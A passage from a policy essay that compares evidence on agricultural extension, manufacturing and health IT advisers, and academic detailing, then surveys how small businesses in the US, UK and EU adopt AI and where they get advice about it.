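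Peer farmers were the most effective teachers in the trial when they were offered the reward. Without it, they did not learn the method themselves, and nobody else in the village took it up. Villagers rated the lead farmers as more trustworthy and talked to them more often, but found the peer farmers more persuasive, especially those whose land and inputs were most like their own. The peer farmers were slightly better off than average, similar to the informal leaders Bohlen and Beal described, who were only a little ahead of their followers.

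The trial compared five peer farmers with one lead farmer because the researchers wanted the options to cost the ministry the same. Some of the peer farmers' advantage might therefore come from having more teachers. But the rewarded peer farmers still did best in villages with a similar number of teachers per head. The estimate of the reward's effect does not have this problem, since it compares five peer farmers who were offered a reward with five who were not.

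BenYishay, in *Can social networks lead to more cost-effective aid?*, puts the cost of information, monitoring and rewards at about $17 per family and the average gain in maize at $77 per family, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. The $17 does not include the family's labour, though, and digging the pits is hard work.

In a later trial in Burkina Faso, trained farmers were asked to pass on what they knew. Adjognon, Nguyen Huy and colleagues found in *Incentivizing Social Learning for the Diffusion of Sustainable Agriculture* that payments conditional on adoption also improved the transfer of information. This is probably because teaching a neighbour takes time, and the neighbour gets the benefit.

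### Where to start in a village

Another trial in Malawi tested whether it matters where in a village's network of friends and relations the trained farmers sit. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2018), in *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, began with a model of a farmer who thinks it equally likely that a new method will pay or not. Each informed neighbour gives an opinion, which is right with probability α. If all D informed neighbours recommend the method, the farmer's estimate of the chance that it pays rises to

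α^D / (α^D + (1 − α)^D)

Suppose α is 0.7, and the method costs $80 and brings in $100 if it works and nothing if it fails. The farmer should try it only if the chance of success is above 80%. One neighbour's recommendation raises the estimate to 70%, which is not enough, and two raise it to 84%. Asking around also takes effort, so a farmer who knows only one informed person may not ask at all.

If one recommendation is enough to persuade a farmer, training two farmers who move in different circles spreads the news to the most people. If farmers need two recommendations, it is better to train two who share many friends. The researchers mapped who talked to whom about farming in 200 villages and used simulations to find the best pair to train under each assumption. They then randomly assigned the villages to four groups. The first group got the pair that would be best if one recommendation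 were enough, and the second got the pair that would be best if farmers needed several. In the third, the researchers chose the pair using distance between houses as a cheap substitute for the map, and in the fourth, the extension agent picked the pair in the usual way.

Over three years, adoption of pit planting rose from zero to about 10% of farmers. Choosing farmers by network raised adoption by about 3 percentage points compared with letting agents choose them. In 45% of the villages where agents chose, nobody besides the chosen farmers had adopted the method after three years. Villages with the closely connected pairs were 56% more likely to have at least one other adopter than villages where agents chose.

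Three points is a modest gain for so much mapping, and few ministries could afford to interview whole villages. The researchers suggest that a handful of interviews would find suitable farmers, but they tested that only by simulation. The failed villages may be the more useful finding, because an AI adviser who trains one café owner in each of ten towns could repeat the same mistake.

### Phones and text messages

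Reaching farmers by phone is much cheaper than visiting them. Shawn Cole and Nilesh Fernando ran a two-year trial with about 1,200 cotton farmers in Gujarat, India. Randomly chosen farmers could call a free line, record a question and hear an agronomist's answer, and they also got regular recorded messages. They used and trusted the service, relied less on their older sources of information, and bought more of the inputs it recommended. But in the version published in 2021, Cole and Fernando found no consistent gain in yields or profits. Farmers would have paid less for the service than it cost to run in the trial, though probably more than it would cost on a large scale.

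Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and colleagues combined six trials of text messages sent to tens of thousands of farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages recommended inputs such as lime, which reduces soil acidity, and raised a farmer's odds of following the advice by 22%. If 10% of farmers would have bought lime anyway, about 12% would buy it after the messages. Repeating a message helped a little, but adding phone calls or more detailed information did not clearly help, and the effect wore off over time. Texts cost so little that two extra buyers per hundred farmers can be enough to justify sending them.

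Both are tests of pushing out advice or answering questions with human experts. Whether chatbots do better is a separate matter.

### Who should advise, how often and at what cost

The trials suggest that people often learn best from someone in similar circumstances, and that such teachers need a reason to teach. In Malawi, unpaid peer farmers did almost nothing, which matters for American extension because volunteers are a large part of it. But 4-H leaders choose to volunteer and often have children in the club, while the Malawian farmers were picked by their neighbours to promote a government technique.

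In every village trial, someone who knew the method trained the farmers first, so the results don't show that professionals are unnecessary. The evidence does count against relying on a single well-placed person to spread the news.

More frequent contact was not obviously better. Kenyan farmers wanted fewer visits, and adding phone calls to text messages made little difference. Contact seems to be useful when there is something new to say or when the farmer has a problem, as when a soybean grower calls a county agent about yellow plants.

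Costs range from a few cents for a text to $17 per family for the Malawian peer farmers, and to about $1,000 a year for each American farm once research and state money are included. These prices are for different services. A text can remind a farmer to buy lime, but it can't replace an agent who digs up a root and looks for nematodes. A cheap service is enough for a simple recommendation that suits nearly everybody, but it would be a mistake to cut an expensive one just because texts cost less per adopter.

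Another limitation is that in most of these trials, the researchers already had good reason to think the recommended practice worked, so they could count adoption as success. For example, pit planting had raised maize yields by 50 to 100% in controlled tests. None of these trials tested an adviser who helps people decide whether a product is any good, or an American county agent.

### The treadmill

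Extension could speed up adoption and raise yields and still leave farmers no richer. Willard Cochrane, an American agricultural economist, explained how in *Farm Prices* (1958), calling the process a treadmill. The first farmers to use a better method profit because they produce more and sell it at the old price. As others follow, the total harvest grows. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so the price has to fall a long way before the whole harvest sells. Early adopters then lose most of their gain, and the remaining farmers must adopt the method to limit their losses or leave farming.

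Suppose each farm in a country grows 1,000 bushels of grain at a cost of $3,000 and sells it for $4 a bushel. A new seed raises the harvest to 1,200 bushels for the same $3,000. Once nearly every farm uses it, output is 20% higher and the price has fallen about 30%.

| | Price per bushel | Profit with new seed | Profit with old seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has adopted | $4.00 | n/a | $1,000 |
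| One farmer has adopted | $4.00 | $1,800 | $1,000 |
| Nearly all have adopted | $2.78 | $333 | −$222 |

In this case, shoppers get 20% more grain for 17% less money. Rate-of-return studies generally count consumers' gains as well as farmers', so they can show a high return on extension while the farmers it serves are getting poorer.

The numbers are invented, and the effect is not always this strong. A region that sells into a large world market can raise its output without moving the price much, and a Malawian family that eats its own maize keeps the whole gain. Subsidies can hold up prices or incomes, but farmers then tend to bid up the price of land, so the money ends up with landowners. Still, the long-run American figures look much as Cochrane would have expected. Between 1948 and 2011, farm output more than doubled while the labour used on farms fell by 78%.

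Extension can't stop a crop's price from falling as a better seed spreads, but it affects who loses. Many agents worked mainly with innovators, which helped those farmers profit while the price was still high. Giving small farmers the same advice sooner shortens the time they spend selling at the lower price with the old seed. Small firms that adopt AI may also see their prices fall. If every bookkeeper in town can do the accounts in half the time, clients will soon expect to pay less.

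Goetz and Davlasheridze found that extension slowed the loss of farmers, which seems to count against the most pessimistic version of this argument. But they compared states, and most farm prices are set in national or world markets. If better advice in Iowa lowers the price of corn everywhere, farmers in Georgia lose income too, and comparing the two states would miss that loss.

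## What happened when other fields copied extension?

Since the 1980s, advisers similar to county agents have worked with small factories, medical practices and doctors who prescribe drugs. On the whole these services have worked, which suggests that extension's success didn't depend only on something peculiar to farming, such as a trial plot that neighbours can see from the road. However, the evidence for two of them has the same weakness as the American farm studies, because clients chose to take part.

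### Small factories

In 1988, when American manufacturers were losing sales to foreign competitors, Congress passed a trade act that created three centres to help smaller firms modernise. By the mid-1990s these had grown into a national network, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, oversees it. Non-profits run more than half the centres, and universities or state governments run the rest.

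Suppose a machine shop with 15 employees keeps delivering late. Someone from a manufacturing extension centre walks through the plant, asks about orders, staffing and accounts, and finds that workers need three hours to reset a machine between jobs. The centre then proposes a project to shorten the reset, and its staff or an outside consultant does the work for a fee. The centre may also offer training or introduce the owner to other local manufacturers who meet to compare methods. Lipscomb, Youtie and colleagues explain in *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension Services on Establishment Performance* (2017) that small firms use the centres because private consultants are more expensive or unavailable, and because the advice is independent and fitted to the firm.

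The network costs about $300 million a year. The federal government pays about a third, and the centres raise the rest from states, client fees and other sources. They serve 7,000 to 8,000 manufacturers a year, or roughly $40,000 per client. Youtie points out in *An Evaluation of the MEP* that the centres' aims of reaching many firms, earning enough revenue and making a difference to each client can conflict. A centre that needs fees has a reason to prefer a plant with 200 workers to a shop with 15. Among the plants that Lipscomb and colleagues could trace, 25% of clients had fewer than 20 employees in 2007, compared with 70% of non-clients.

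Early evidence on manufacturing extension was encouraging. *Evaluating the impact of manufacturing extension on productivity growth* (Jarmin, 1999) used census records to compare client plants with others and found that clients had between 3.4 and 16% higher growth in output per worker from 1987 to 1992. Firms that are already growing may be more likely to ask for help, so Jarmin also used a method based on location. Plants in a metropolitan area with a centre were more likely to become clients, and the presence of a centre should otherwise have little to do with how fast a plant improves.

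Lipscomb and colleagues extended the work to 2007 and got weaker results. The table gives their estimates of how clients' value added per employee compared with that of non-clients that started from similar productivity. Value added is sales less the cost of materials and similar inputs. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Employees at the plant | 1997–2002 | 2002–2007 |
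|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | +5.3%* | +3.4% |
| 20–99 | +1.2% | −0.6% |
| 100–249 | −1.2% | −7.7%* |
| 250–499 | +0.4% | −7.2%* |
| 500 or more | −0.2% | +1.0% |
| All plants | +1.9%* | −1.4% |

Lipscomb and colleagues summarise the results for 2002–2007 as generally positive and significant, but the estimate for all plants is slightly negative in one main model and only about 1% in the other, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Sales per production worker grew 2.6% more among clients. The most consistent gains were in the smallest plants, which probably have few other sources of advice. Those plants employ so few people that even a large improvement would barely change national productivity, but that is a poor reason to neglect them if the purpose is to help small firms.

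Two problems make these numbers hard to interpret. The researchers could match only about a fifth of the 38,000 client plants to census records, so some clients were probably left in the comparison group, which would hide part of any benefit. They also tried to correct for self-selection with an approach like Jarmin's, using several variables, including the age of the plant and how rural its county was, but found no correction that worked in every period.

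Clients were also 18% less likely to close between 1997 and 2007. This looks like the programme's best result, but a plant had to stay open long enough to become a client, so clients would tend to appear to last longer even if the help did nothing.

The network has lasted more than 35 years, but its federal funding is no longer secure. On 1 April 2025, NIST wrote to ten centres to stop their funding without first consulting Congress, according to Peters and Cantwell (2025), two senators who asked Congress's auditors to investigate. The Century Foundation's *Safeguarding the MEP Program Is Critical to Revitalizing American Manufacturing* later reported that those ten were safe for the time being. NIST's budget request that summer proposed eliminating the programme's $175 million (NIST, 2025). In October, NIST's acting director announced the end of the federal programme because it was "not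 consistent with the Secretary's priorities", according to IndustryWeek's *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress’ Allocation*.

In a December letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), senators objected that 65,000 manufacturers would lose services. That is many times the number of clients the centres served in a year a decade earlier, so it probably includes manufacturers that had much lighter contact with them. Congress kept the funding, and NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows $175 million enacted for 2026, compared with a request of zero.

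State centres can't be paid from an appropriation until an agency signs their contracts. IndustryWeek's *Trump's New Budget Eliminates MEPs; Eight States Without Contracts* reported that nine state centres had not received contracts due by 1 April 2026. The president's 2027 request again proposed to end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, calling it "underperforming and unnecessary". Supporters can cite *President's 2027 Budget to Kill Manufacturing Extension Partnership*, which credits the network with helping companies achieve $15 billion in benefits in fiscal year 2024. Such totals come from asking clients what the help was worth, and the plant-level studies neither confirm a benefit that large nor show that the programme has failed.

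### Medical practices and their software

The health IT Regional Extension Centers are the closest precedent for public advice on AI, because their staff helped small organisations choose and use software sold by private vendors. Congress funded them in 2009 through the HITECH Act, which tried to move American doctors from paper files to electronic records. In 2007, fewer than 4% of office-based doctors had a fully functional electronic system. *Evaluation of the Regional Extension Center Program* (American Institutes for Research, 2016), written for the federal health IT office, describes how that office modelled the centres on agricultural extension. The office gave grants to 60 local organisations, and the whole programme cost more than $700 million.

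The target was to help 100,000 providers, chiefly doctors, nurses and other clinicians in small primary care practices, rural clinics and practices with many poor patients. Each centre received $500,000 to $750,000 a year for the first two years. After that it earned up to $5,000 per provider, in stages, as the provider enrolled, adopted a system and met a federal standard called "meaningful use". The first stage of the standard required, among other things, electronic prescribing and automatic checks for dangerous drug combinations. Doctors had their own reason to take part, because Medicare would pay a doctor who met the standard up to $44,000 over five years, and Medicaid up to $63,750 over six.

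Staff typically contacted each practice at least every two weeks and did most of the work face to face. They checked what equipment the practice had, helped it compare products, reorganised how patients and paperwork moved through the office, and dealt with the vendor when something broke. In rural areas the centres hired people who already lived there. One adviser remembered doctors crying or swearing in frustration, and staff learned to tell them that this stage was normal and would pass.

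Advisers had more trouble with the software than with the doctors. Vendors had rushed products to market while the federal payments lasted. One vendor's employee counted 700 vendors and 1,300 certified products. Some certified products could not produce the required reports, although federal certification was supposed to guarantee that a product could meet the standard. Advisers also complained of inaccurate advertising, poor training, long waits for support and extra charges for essential features. A few practices had to replace their system and start again.

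The centres met their targets. *The Health IT Regional Extension Center Program*, by Lynch, Kendall and colleagues, followed all 62 grants. By June 2013 the centres had recruited almost 134,000 primary care providers, 44% of the national total, according to Healthcare Innovation's *HSR releases REC study* (2014). That comes to about $5,200 of federal money per provider. By the end of 2014, more than 100,000 participants had met the standard.

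Many of these doctors would have bought a system anyway, since adoption was already rising and the government was paying for it. American Institutes for Research therefore surveyed primary care doctors in 2014 and compared participants with similar doctors who had not enrolled. Among doctors who did not already have a system, 89% of participants had adopted one, compared with 58% of non-participants. The gap was larger for federal payments, which 68% of participants and 12% of non-participants had received.

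Self-selection alone could produce a large gap, as it can when agents visit the better farmers. Doctors who already planned to claim the payment had more reason to enrol than doctors who would never bother with the paperwork. The evaluators matched doctors on observable characteristics, such as the make-up of the practice, but did not ask non-participants why they had stayed out. The centres also had a financial reason to recruit doctors who were likely to succeed. Healthcare Dive cites an earlier government report, from 2012, in which Medicare doctors who worked with a centre were only twice as likely to receive a payment.

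Some of the errors, though, would make the programme look less useful than it was. A quarter of the non-participants who answered the question said that a centre had helped them, perhaps through a public workshop. The centres probably did speed up adoption, especially for small practices that had no hospital or insurer to turn to, but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

It also does not follow that the doctors were better off. Participants found adoption about as difficult as other doctors did, and 74% of them thought electronic records improved patient care, compared with 80% of non-participants. The evaluators suggest that the centres brought in sceptics who felt compelled to adopt. They also cite a study's projection that only 27% of practices would recover the cost of their system. The government had decided in advance that doctors should have electronic records and paid the centres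 for adoption, so advisers earned nothing by telling a practice to wait for a better product.

The last grants were due to end by January 2016, and only 22 centres had secured money to continue. Two thirds of the centres had never charged practices. Of the 17 centres the evaluators studied closely, four had tried charging and stopped because it put doctors off. Louisiana's centre asked solo doctors for $500 to $1,250, far less than the service cost. Experienced advisers left for hospitals and vendors. Where subcontractors had made the visits, doctors remembered the subcontractor's name and felt no loyalty to the centre. Doctors kept their software, but many small practices lost the person who had helped them use it, just as the government was about to require more of those practices.

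### Visits to doctors about drugs

Academic detailing has much stronger evidence behind it. Its model was the drug company's sales representative, or "detailer", rather than the county agent. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai, researchers at Harvard, saw that these representatives changed what doctors prescribed by visiting them one at a time, and asked whether somebody with nothing to sell could do the same. The result is much like extension. Researchers review and summarize the evidence on a condition. A trained pharmacist or nurse then takes the summary to the doctor's office, asks how the doctor treats patients with that condition, and responds to the doctor's reasons.

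Avorn and Soumerai published a randomised trial in 1983 that covered 435 doctors in Arkansas, New Hampshire, Vermont and the District of Columbia. It targeted drugs that doctors were prescribing too often, including a weak painkiller and drugs that were supposed to improve blood flow to the brain. One group of doctors was offered visits from a pharmacist along with printed material, a second got only the printed material, and a third got nothing. The doctors offered visits prescribed 14% less of the targeted drugs than the third group. Printed material alone made no significant difference. Soumerai and Avorn estimated in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making* that such a programme could save two to three times what it cost.

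In later trials, the method usually worked, but its effects were modest. A 2007 Cochrane Collaboration review of 69 randomised trials found a median change in prescribing of 4.8 percentage points. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies published since then. In the 36 most reliable studies, the median change was 4.0 points in the intended direction. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.3 to 11.3 points, and only 36 of 67 outcomes improved significantly.

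A drop of four percentage points may be no smaller than the 14% cut of 1983, because the 14% was a proportion of existing prescriptions. If 30% of patients were getting a drug, a 14% cut would bring the share down to about 26%, a drop of about four points.

The reviewers include Avorn, and at least one has ties to Alosa Health, a non-profit that runs such visits, so they had a stake in the findings. But they do report the failures. In one American trial, computer alerts alone cut prescriptions for heavily advertised sleeping pills about as much as alerts combined with a teaching session. British pharmacists who visited practices to encourage cheaper antidepressants made no difference. Visits combined with something else, such as a report on the doctor's own prescribing, improved 68% of outcomes, compared with 34% for visits alone.

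Academic detailers often advise doctors to use less of a product, whereas factory advisers and health IT staff, like county agents, mostly worked to help clients adopt something. The prescribing trials are therefore the best evidence that a neutral visitor can also persuade people to cut back on something a sales force is promoting.

### Paying for software instead

Britain and Canada tried to get small firms to adopt software mainly by making it cheaper. Help to Grow: Digital opened in January 2022 and offered British firms half the first year's cost of approved software, up to £5,000. It covered accounting and customer-management packages at first and online sales later, with advice on a website. The government hoped to reach 100,000 firms in three years, but firms used hundreds or low thousands of vouchers. It closed the scheme in February 2023, citing low take-up.

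The rules were partly to blame. At first, firms had to have at least five employees, be buying that kind of software for the first time, and choose from a short list. But the discount probably also addressed the wrong obstacle. A firm that paid £30 a month for accounting software would have saved £180 in a year, which is little compared with the cost of the time spent choosing a package, moving records and training staff. A related scheme, Help to Grow: Management, offered owners a 12-week business school course and a mentor at a 90% discount. It also fell short of its target, but thousands of owners enrolled and the government kept it going after the vouchers ended.

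The Canada Digital Adoption Program, announced in 2021 with C$4 billion over four years, was meant to reach 160,000 businesses. Small shops could get up to C$2,400 towards selling online. Larger firms could get up to C$15,000 to cover 90% of the cost of hiring a consultant to write a technology plan, and could then borrow up to C$100,000 interest-free to carry it out. Canadian firms were much keener than British ones, but the tens of thousands that appear to have taken part were well short of the target. The government closed the larger grant to new applicants in February 2024 because its money was fully committed, and closed the smaller one later that year.

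Canada's scheme did include advisers, which may be why more firms used it. But the advisers were private consultants who were paid for delivering a plan, whether or not it was any good. Because firms paid only a tenth of the price, high demand is weak evidence that the advice was worth having.

### Visits, neutrality and lasting money

Personal contact was associated with success in most of these cases, and the 1983 trial tested its effect directly by sending the same printed material with and without a visitor. It is less clear whether the contact must be one-to-one. Rome and colleagues found that one-to-one visits improved 20 of 29 outcomes, compared with 16 of 38 for other formats, but these results came from different studies of different drugs. *Academic Detailing Compared with Group Meetings to Change Drug Prescribing* cites three earlier trials that compared individual and group visits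 directly, only one of which found a significant difference. Some health IT centres also ran groups for practices that used the same product, partly because doctors who used it every day knew it better than the advisers did.

Neutrality helped the centres win trust, but it did not help them judge which product was best. Nobody could know 1,300 products well, and a vendor's employee argued that a centre should pick about five and learn them thoroughly. The advice was self-interested but sensible. Several centres tried to arrange preferred vendors or group discounts, with little success, because large vendors saw no reason to make concessions and doctors chose on colleagues' recommendations anyway. Academic detailers were just as neutral, but they also had clinical trials of the drugs they discussed, whereas the health IT advisers had only a certificate that did not show whether a product was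 usable.

Temporary money was enough to get software installed, but the centres then lost the staff who knew how to support it. MEP has lasted longer, partly because states and clients share the cost, though this has not protected it from a hostile administration. Academic detailing has the most obvious funder. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large national programme, buys the drugs its own doctors prescribe, so savings from better prescribing can pay for the visits. By contrast, when MEP helps a machine shop learn to deliver on time, the shop and its customers gain, and the government gets back only what it collects in tax.

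## Who advises small businesses and citizens about AI now?

The health IT centres could find out which medical practices still kept paper files. It is harder to tell which firms use AI. Surveys from November and December 2025 put American use at 18%, 41% and 78%, and all three could be right.

### How many firms and people use AI

In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) traces most of the gap to what each survey counts. Suppose a town has nine shops with 5 staff each and one factory with 155. Only the factory uses AI, and 80 of its workers use it themselves. A survey of firms would put AI use at 10%, and a survey of workers would put it at 40%. Weighting each firm by its staff would give 78%, the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

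The 18% figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which counts firms, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. An adviser to small businesses should start from the Census figure, because the others mostly describe large employers.

The wording of survey questions also affects measured AI use. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", so a bakery that used it only to write adverts could answer no. After the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, measured use rose almost immediately from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The European Union's survey asks about each of eight kinds of AI, which probably reminds owners of uses they would otherwise forget.

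The table gives recent official figures by size of firm. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the American figures, which are averages of six surveys up to early October 2026. The European figures are for 2025, and the British figures, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), are for June 2026.

| Staff | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 21–23% | not surveyed | 28% |
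| 10–49 | 22–24% | 17% | n/a |
| 50–249 | 28–34% | 30% | n/a |
| 250 or more | 41% | 55% | 49% |

AI use among small American firms has only recently begun to rise. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 staff, and put use below 20% in firms with four or fewer. By October, average use among firms with one to four staff was 23%. Use among all American employers rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

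These figures have weaknesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau approached for its detailed AI questions replied. The survey also leaves out farms. Figures from the next few months may be hard to compare with recent ones. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

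Other published figures are much higher, and they often come from surveys of a company's or an association's own contacts. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) cites a survey by the British Chambers of Commerce and Atos, which sells IT services, that found 54% of firms use AI. The official British figure three months later was 35% of firms with ten or more staff.

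AI use is more common among individuals than among firms. In the November 2025 survey that Allen used, about 41% of American workers used generative AI (tools that write text or make images) for work, and about half of the population used it outside work. In the EU, 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used it in the three months before the 2025 survey. In Britain, 55% of employed and self-employed people said in mid-2026 that they used AI for work or study. An owner who says the firm doesn't use AI may therefore not know that staff do, so it would help for an adviser to ask the staff too.

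### No information, or no use?

In early 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran a telephone survey of 3,500 firms with at least five staff, asking what kept them from adopting AI. Firms could give several reasons. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), 71% had not identified a use for it, 60% lacked the skills and 23% thought it cost too much. Of all the firms, 80% had no plans to adopt AI, and 81% of those had not identified a use, so about two thirds of all the firms had neither plans to adopt AI nor a use in mind for it.

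That answer can come from owners who looked and found nothing or from owners who never looked, and follow-up interviews included both. Some firms thought AI was irrelevant to their trade, while the manager of a medium-sized firm wanted to use AI to log statistical data but was still "figuring out how it's done".

*Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, a Bulgarian business body, reports on European firms that had considered AI but did not use it. Of these, 70% cited a lack of expertise and only 18% said AI was not useful. The council concludes that firms need training and legal guidance more than demonstrations. But this group was only 11% of European firms with ten or more staff. About 20% used AI, and 69% had never considered it. The survey gives no reasons for the 69%, which are the firms an extension agent would most want to understand.

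The smallest American firms are the most dismissive of AI. JBizNews' *U.S. Census Bureau Finds Only 18% of American Businesses Are Using AI* (2026) reports that nearly 82% of those with fewer than five employees called it "not applicable" to their business. The article does not specify, but this is probably a share of non-users, because 82% of all such firms would be nearly every one that did not use AI. Owners say similar things about new technology in general. When NFIB (2025), an American small-business association, asked owners why they had not introduced any lately, a quarter said nothing on the market would meaningfully improve their business, and 19% said that what they had bought three to five years earlier still worked.

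Some of these owners must be right that they have no use for AI, just as many farmers in western Kansas were right not to plant hybrid corn. A roofer with two employees who writes three quotes a week and a letting agent who answers sixty nearly identical enquiries a day might both tell a survey that they see no use for it. An adviser who spent an hour with each would probably leave the roofer alone and help the letting agent try a drafting tool on last week's enquiries. Nobody knows how many firms are like the roofer, so it is unsafe to attribute the whole gap between large and small firms to a shortage of advice.

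### Firms and farmers already trying it

Other owners have started using AI without waiting for advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Small Businesses in New Jersey* (2026), a Rutgers University study, examined firms in Middlesex County, especially those owned by women and minorities. The firms were already trying AI in a range of tasks. The researchers thought the main difficulty was moving from experiments to confident and responsible use, and they recommended practical help fitted to each industry, especially for the smallest businesses.

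The study was exploratory, and owners who agree to discuss AI with a university are probably more interested in it than other owners nearby. The study also treats fuller use of AI as the goal. Some of these firms would do better to drop the tool after trying it, and they would be slow to learn this from guidance designed to move every firm toward fuller use.

Little Apple Post's *Survey* (2026) describes a poll by the marketing firm MorganMyers in which 75% of American farmers and ranchers had used tools such as ChatGPT, mostly for research, letters, planning and paperwork. Many said a person should check AI's recommendations before acting on them. Smaller farms and older farmers used AI less.

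Nearly half of those who had tried AI used it at least weekly. Farmers can call a county agent with questions about AI, but most shopkeepers have no equivalent. Governments have begun to set up advisory programmes.

### Where the advice comes from

Many small firms probably start using AI without talking to anybody. In the British survey, 27% of the firms using AI had spent nothing on it in 2024, and ONS found that free software was the most common way for firms in retail, hospitality and manufacturing to adopt it. Firms also decide quickly. About 71% of British adopters had considered AI for around a year before using it, while Iowa farmers took about five years between hearing of hybrid corn and planting any. The British firms were early adopters, so later ones may take longer, but an adviser would have less time to reach firms than a county agent had to reach farmers.

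For these firms, vendors' help pages and tutorials are the closest thing to advice. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all offer free or cheap courses, and many vendors offer free trials or credits. The courses can be good, and vendors know their products best. But free credits encourage a firm to build its routines around one product before comparing prices.

Consultants sell more tailored help, and some give away useful material to attract clients. Kent Applied, whose chart of Census figures appears above, sells AI services to healthcare organisations, and its website has a free quiz to help visitors decide which of its 25 services they need. A consultant like this has an incentive to conclude that the client needs a project, though it has no reason to favour one AI company.

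Trade bodies are closer to their members, though they may also be campaigning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026) describes how the Chamber took small-business owners to Congress that autumn to talk about the benefits of AI and ask for one national set of rules. The owners gave specific, believable examples, such as turning a scanned shipping document into a spreadsheet in about a minute instead of an hour. None of those quoted had tried AI and given it up. The Chamber also reports that firms using AI were at least seven percentage points more likely to report growth in sales, profit and staff, but growing firms have more money and more reason to try new tools.

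Other owners and customers also affect whether firms adopt AI, as neighbours influenced farmers' adoption of hybrid corn. One very small British transport firm told DSIT's interviewers that "everyone seems to be using it", when 16% of firms were using AI. Many businesses already using AI believed that most others were too. That impression could push a firm to adopt AI before it has found a use for it. A builder said the firm's new technology came mainly from its larger clients.

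Social media spreads practical tips quickly, but viewers often can't tell whether the presenter earns a commission on the tool. Libraries and schools have less to sell. A public library can offer a beginners' class or help at a desk, and a pupil may teach a parent what a chatbot is, but neither is likely to know whether a particular booking system suits a hairdresser.

People can also ask an AI system whether to use AI. This is free and available at any hour, and a chatbot can ask about the business and suggest something to try. However, the chatbot's maker has an interest in the answer. In early 2026 OpenAI also began testing adverts in ChatGPT, though it labels them and keeps them separate from the replies. A chatbot also has no record of how a product worked out for similar businesses, which an experienced local adviser would gradually build up.

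Official surveys cover use and barriers in far more detail than sources of advice, so the relative importance of all these is uncertain.

### Training that vendors pay for

Vendors also fund courses taught by schools, charities and business groups, so local organizations that people trust end up teaching material in which the vendor has an interest. Three American cases differ in how much control the vendor kept.

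In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years. The union runs the academy, and having three rival funders makes it harder for any one of them to use the lessons to promote its own products. But none of the three would gain if the academy persuaded schools to use less AI.

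Google kept more control over the content. In April 2024 its charitable arm announced a $75 million fund to help non-profits and other organisations teach AI skills to a million Americans. Those organisations could use AI Essentials, a beginners' course that Google had written and just released. To its credit, the course teaches people to ask whether a task suits generative AI. But it is easier for a vendor to advise against using AI for one task than to advise against buying the product.

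OpenAI's Small Business AI Jam, in November 2025, was the closest to a sales event. OpenAI ran workshops in several cities for about 1,000 owners, who used its products to build tools for their own businesses. Its partners included the delivery company DoorDash and SCORE, a non-profit network of volunteer business mentors that the Small Business Administration helps to fund. Owners probably learned more from a day of building than they would have from a lecture. But a workshop designed around one company's product is unlikely to teach them that a competitor's is cheaper or that a spreadsheet would be enough.

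Vendor funding does not have to bias advice. Tractor makers paid for the Nebraska tests, but the state wrote the tests and published the results. A public body that accepts training money from an AI company could ask for similar independence, including the right to teach competitors' products and to advise clients not to buy anything.

### Whom people trust about AI

Survey researchers more often ask people whom they trust to build or govern AI than whom they would ask for advice about it. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

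The University of Queensland and KPMG surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries for a study published in 2023. People had most confidence in national universities, research institutions and defence organisations, and least in governments and commercial companies. A university helped run the study, and people who trust a university's scientists may still not think of asking them about invoicing software. The result is still mildly encouraging for a service that land-grant universities would run with government money, and it suggests that the service should carry the university's name.

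Trust in the tools themselves also depends on knowledge. British firms that did not use AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they had little idea of how it would work in their business. An adviser who shows them how may raise their trust, but advisers should sometimes make firms more cautious. Only a few of the firms that DSIT interviewed had a set procedure for checking AI's output, and one large firm said that its use of ChatGPT needed no oversight.

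### Claims that were not true

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising. Several of its cases involved products for small businesses:

- DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" and offered to check a small firm's website for hundreds of legal violations, using only an email address. The FTC said in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.
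- Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC said in 2025 that independent testing had put it at 53% on general text, which is little better than tossing a coin.
- Air AI sold software that it said could replace human sales staff, along with coaching and the right to resell it. The FTC sued in August 2025 and said that some buyers, many of them small-business owners, had lost as much as $250,000.

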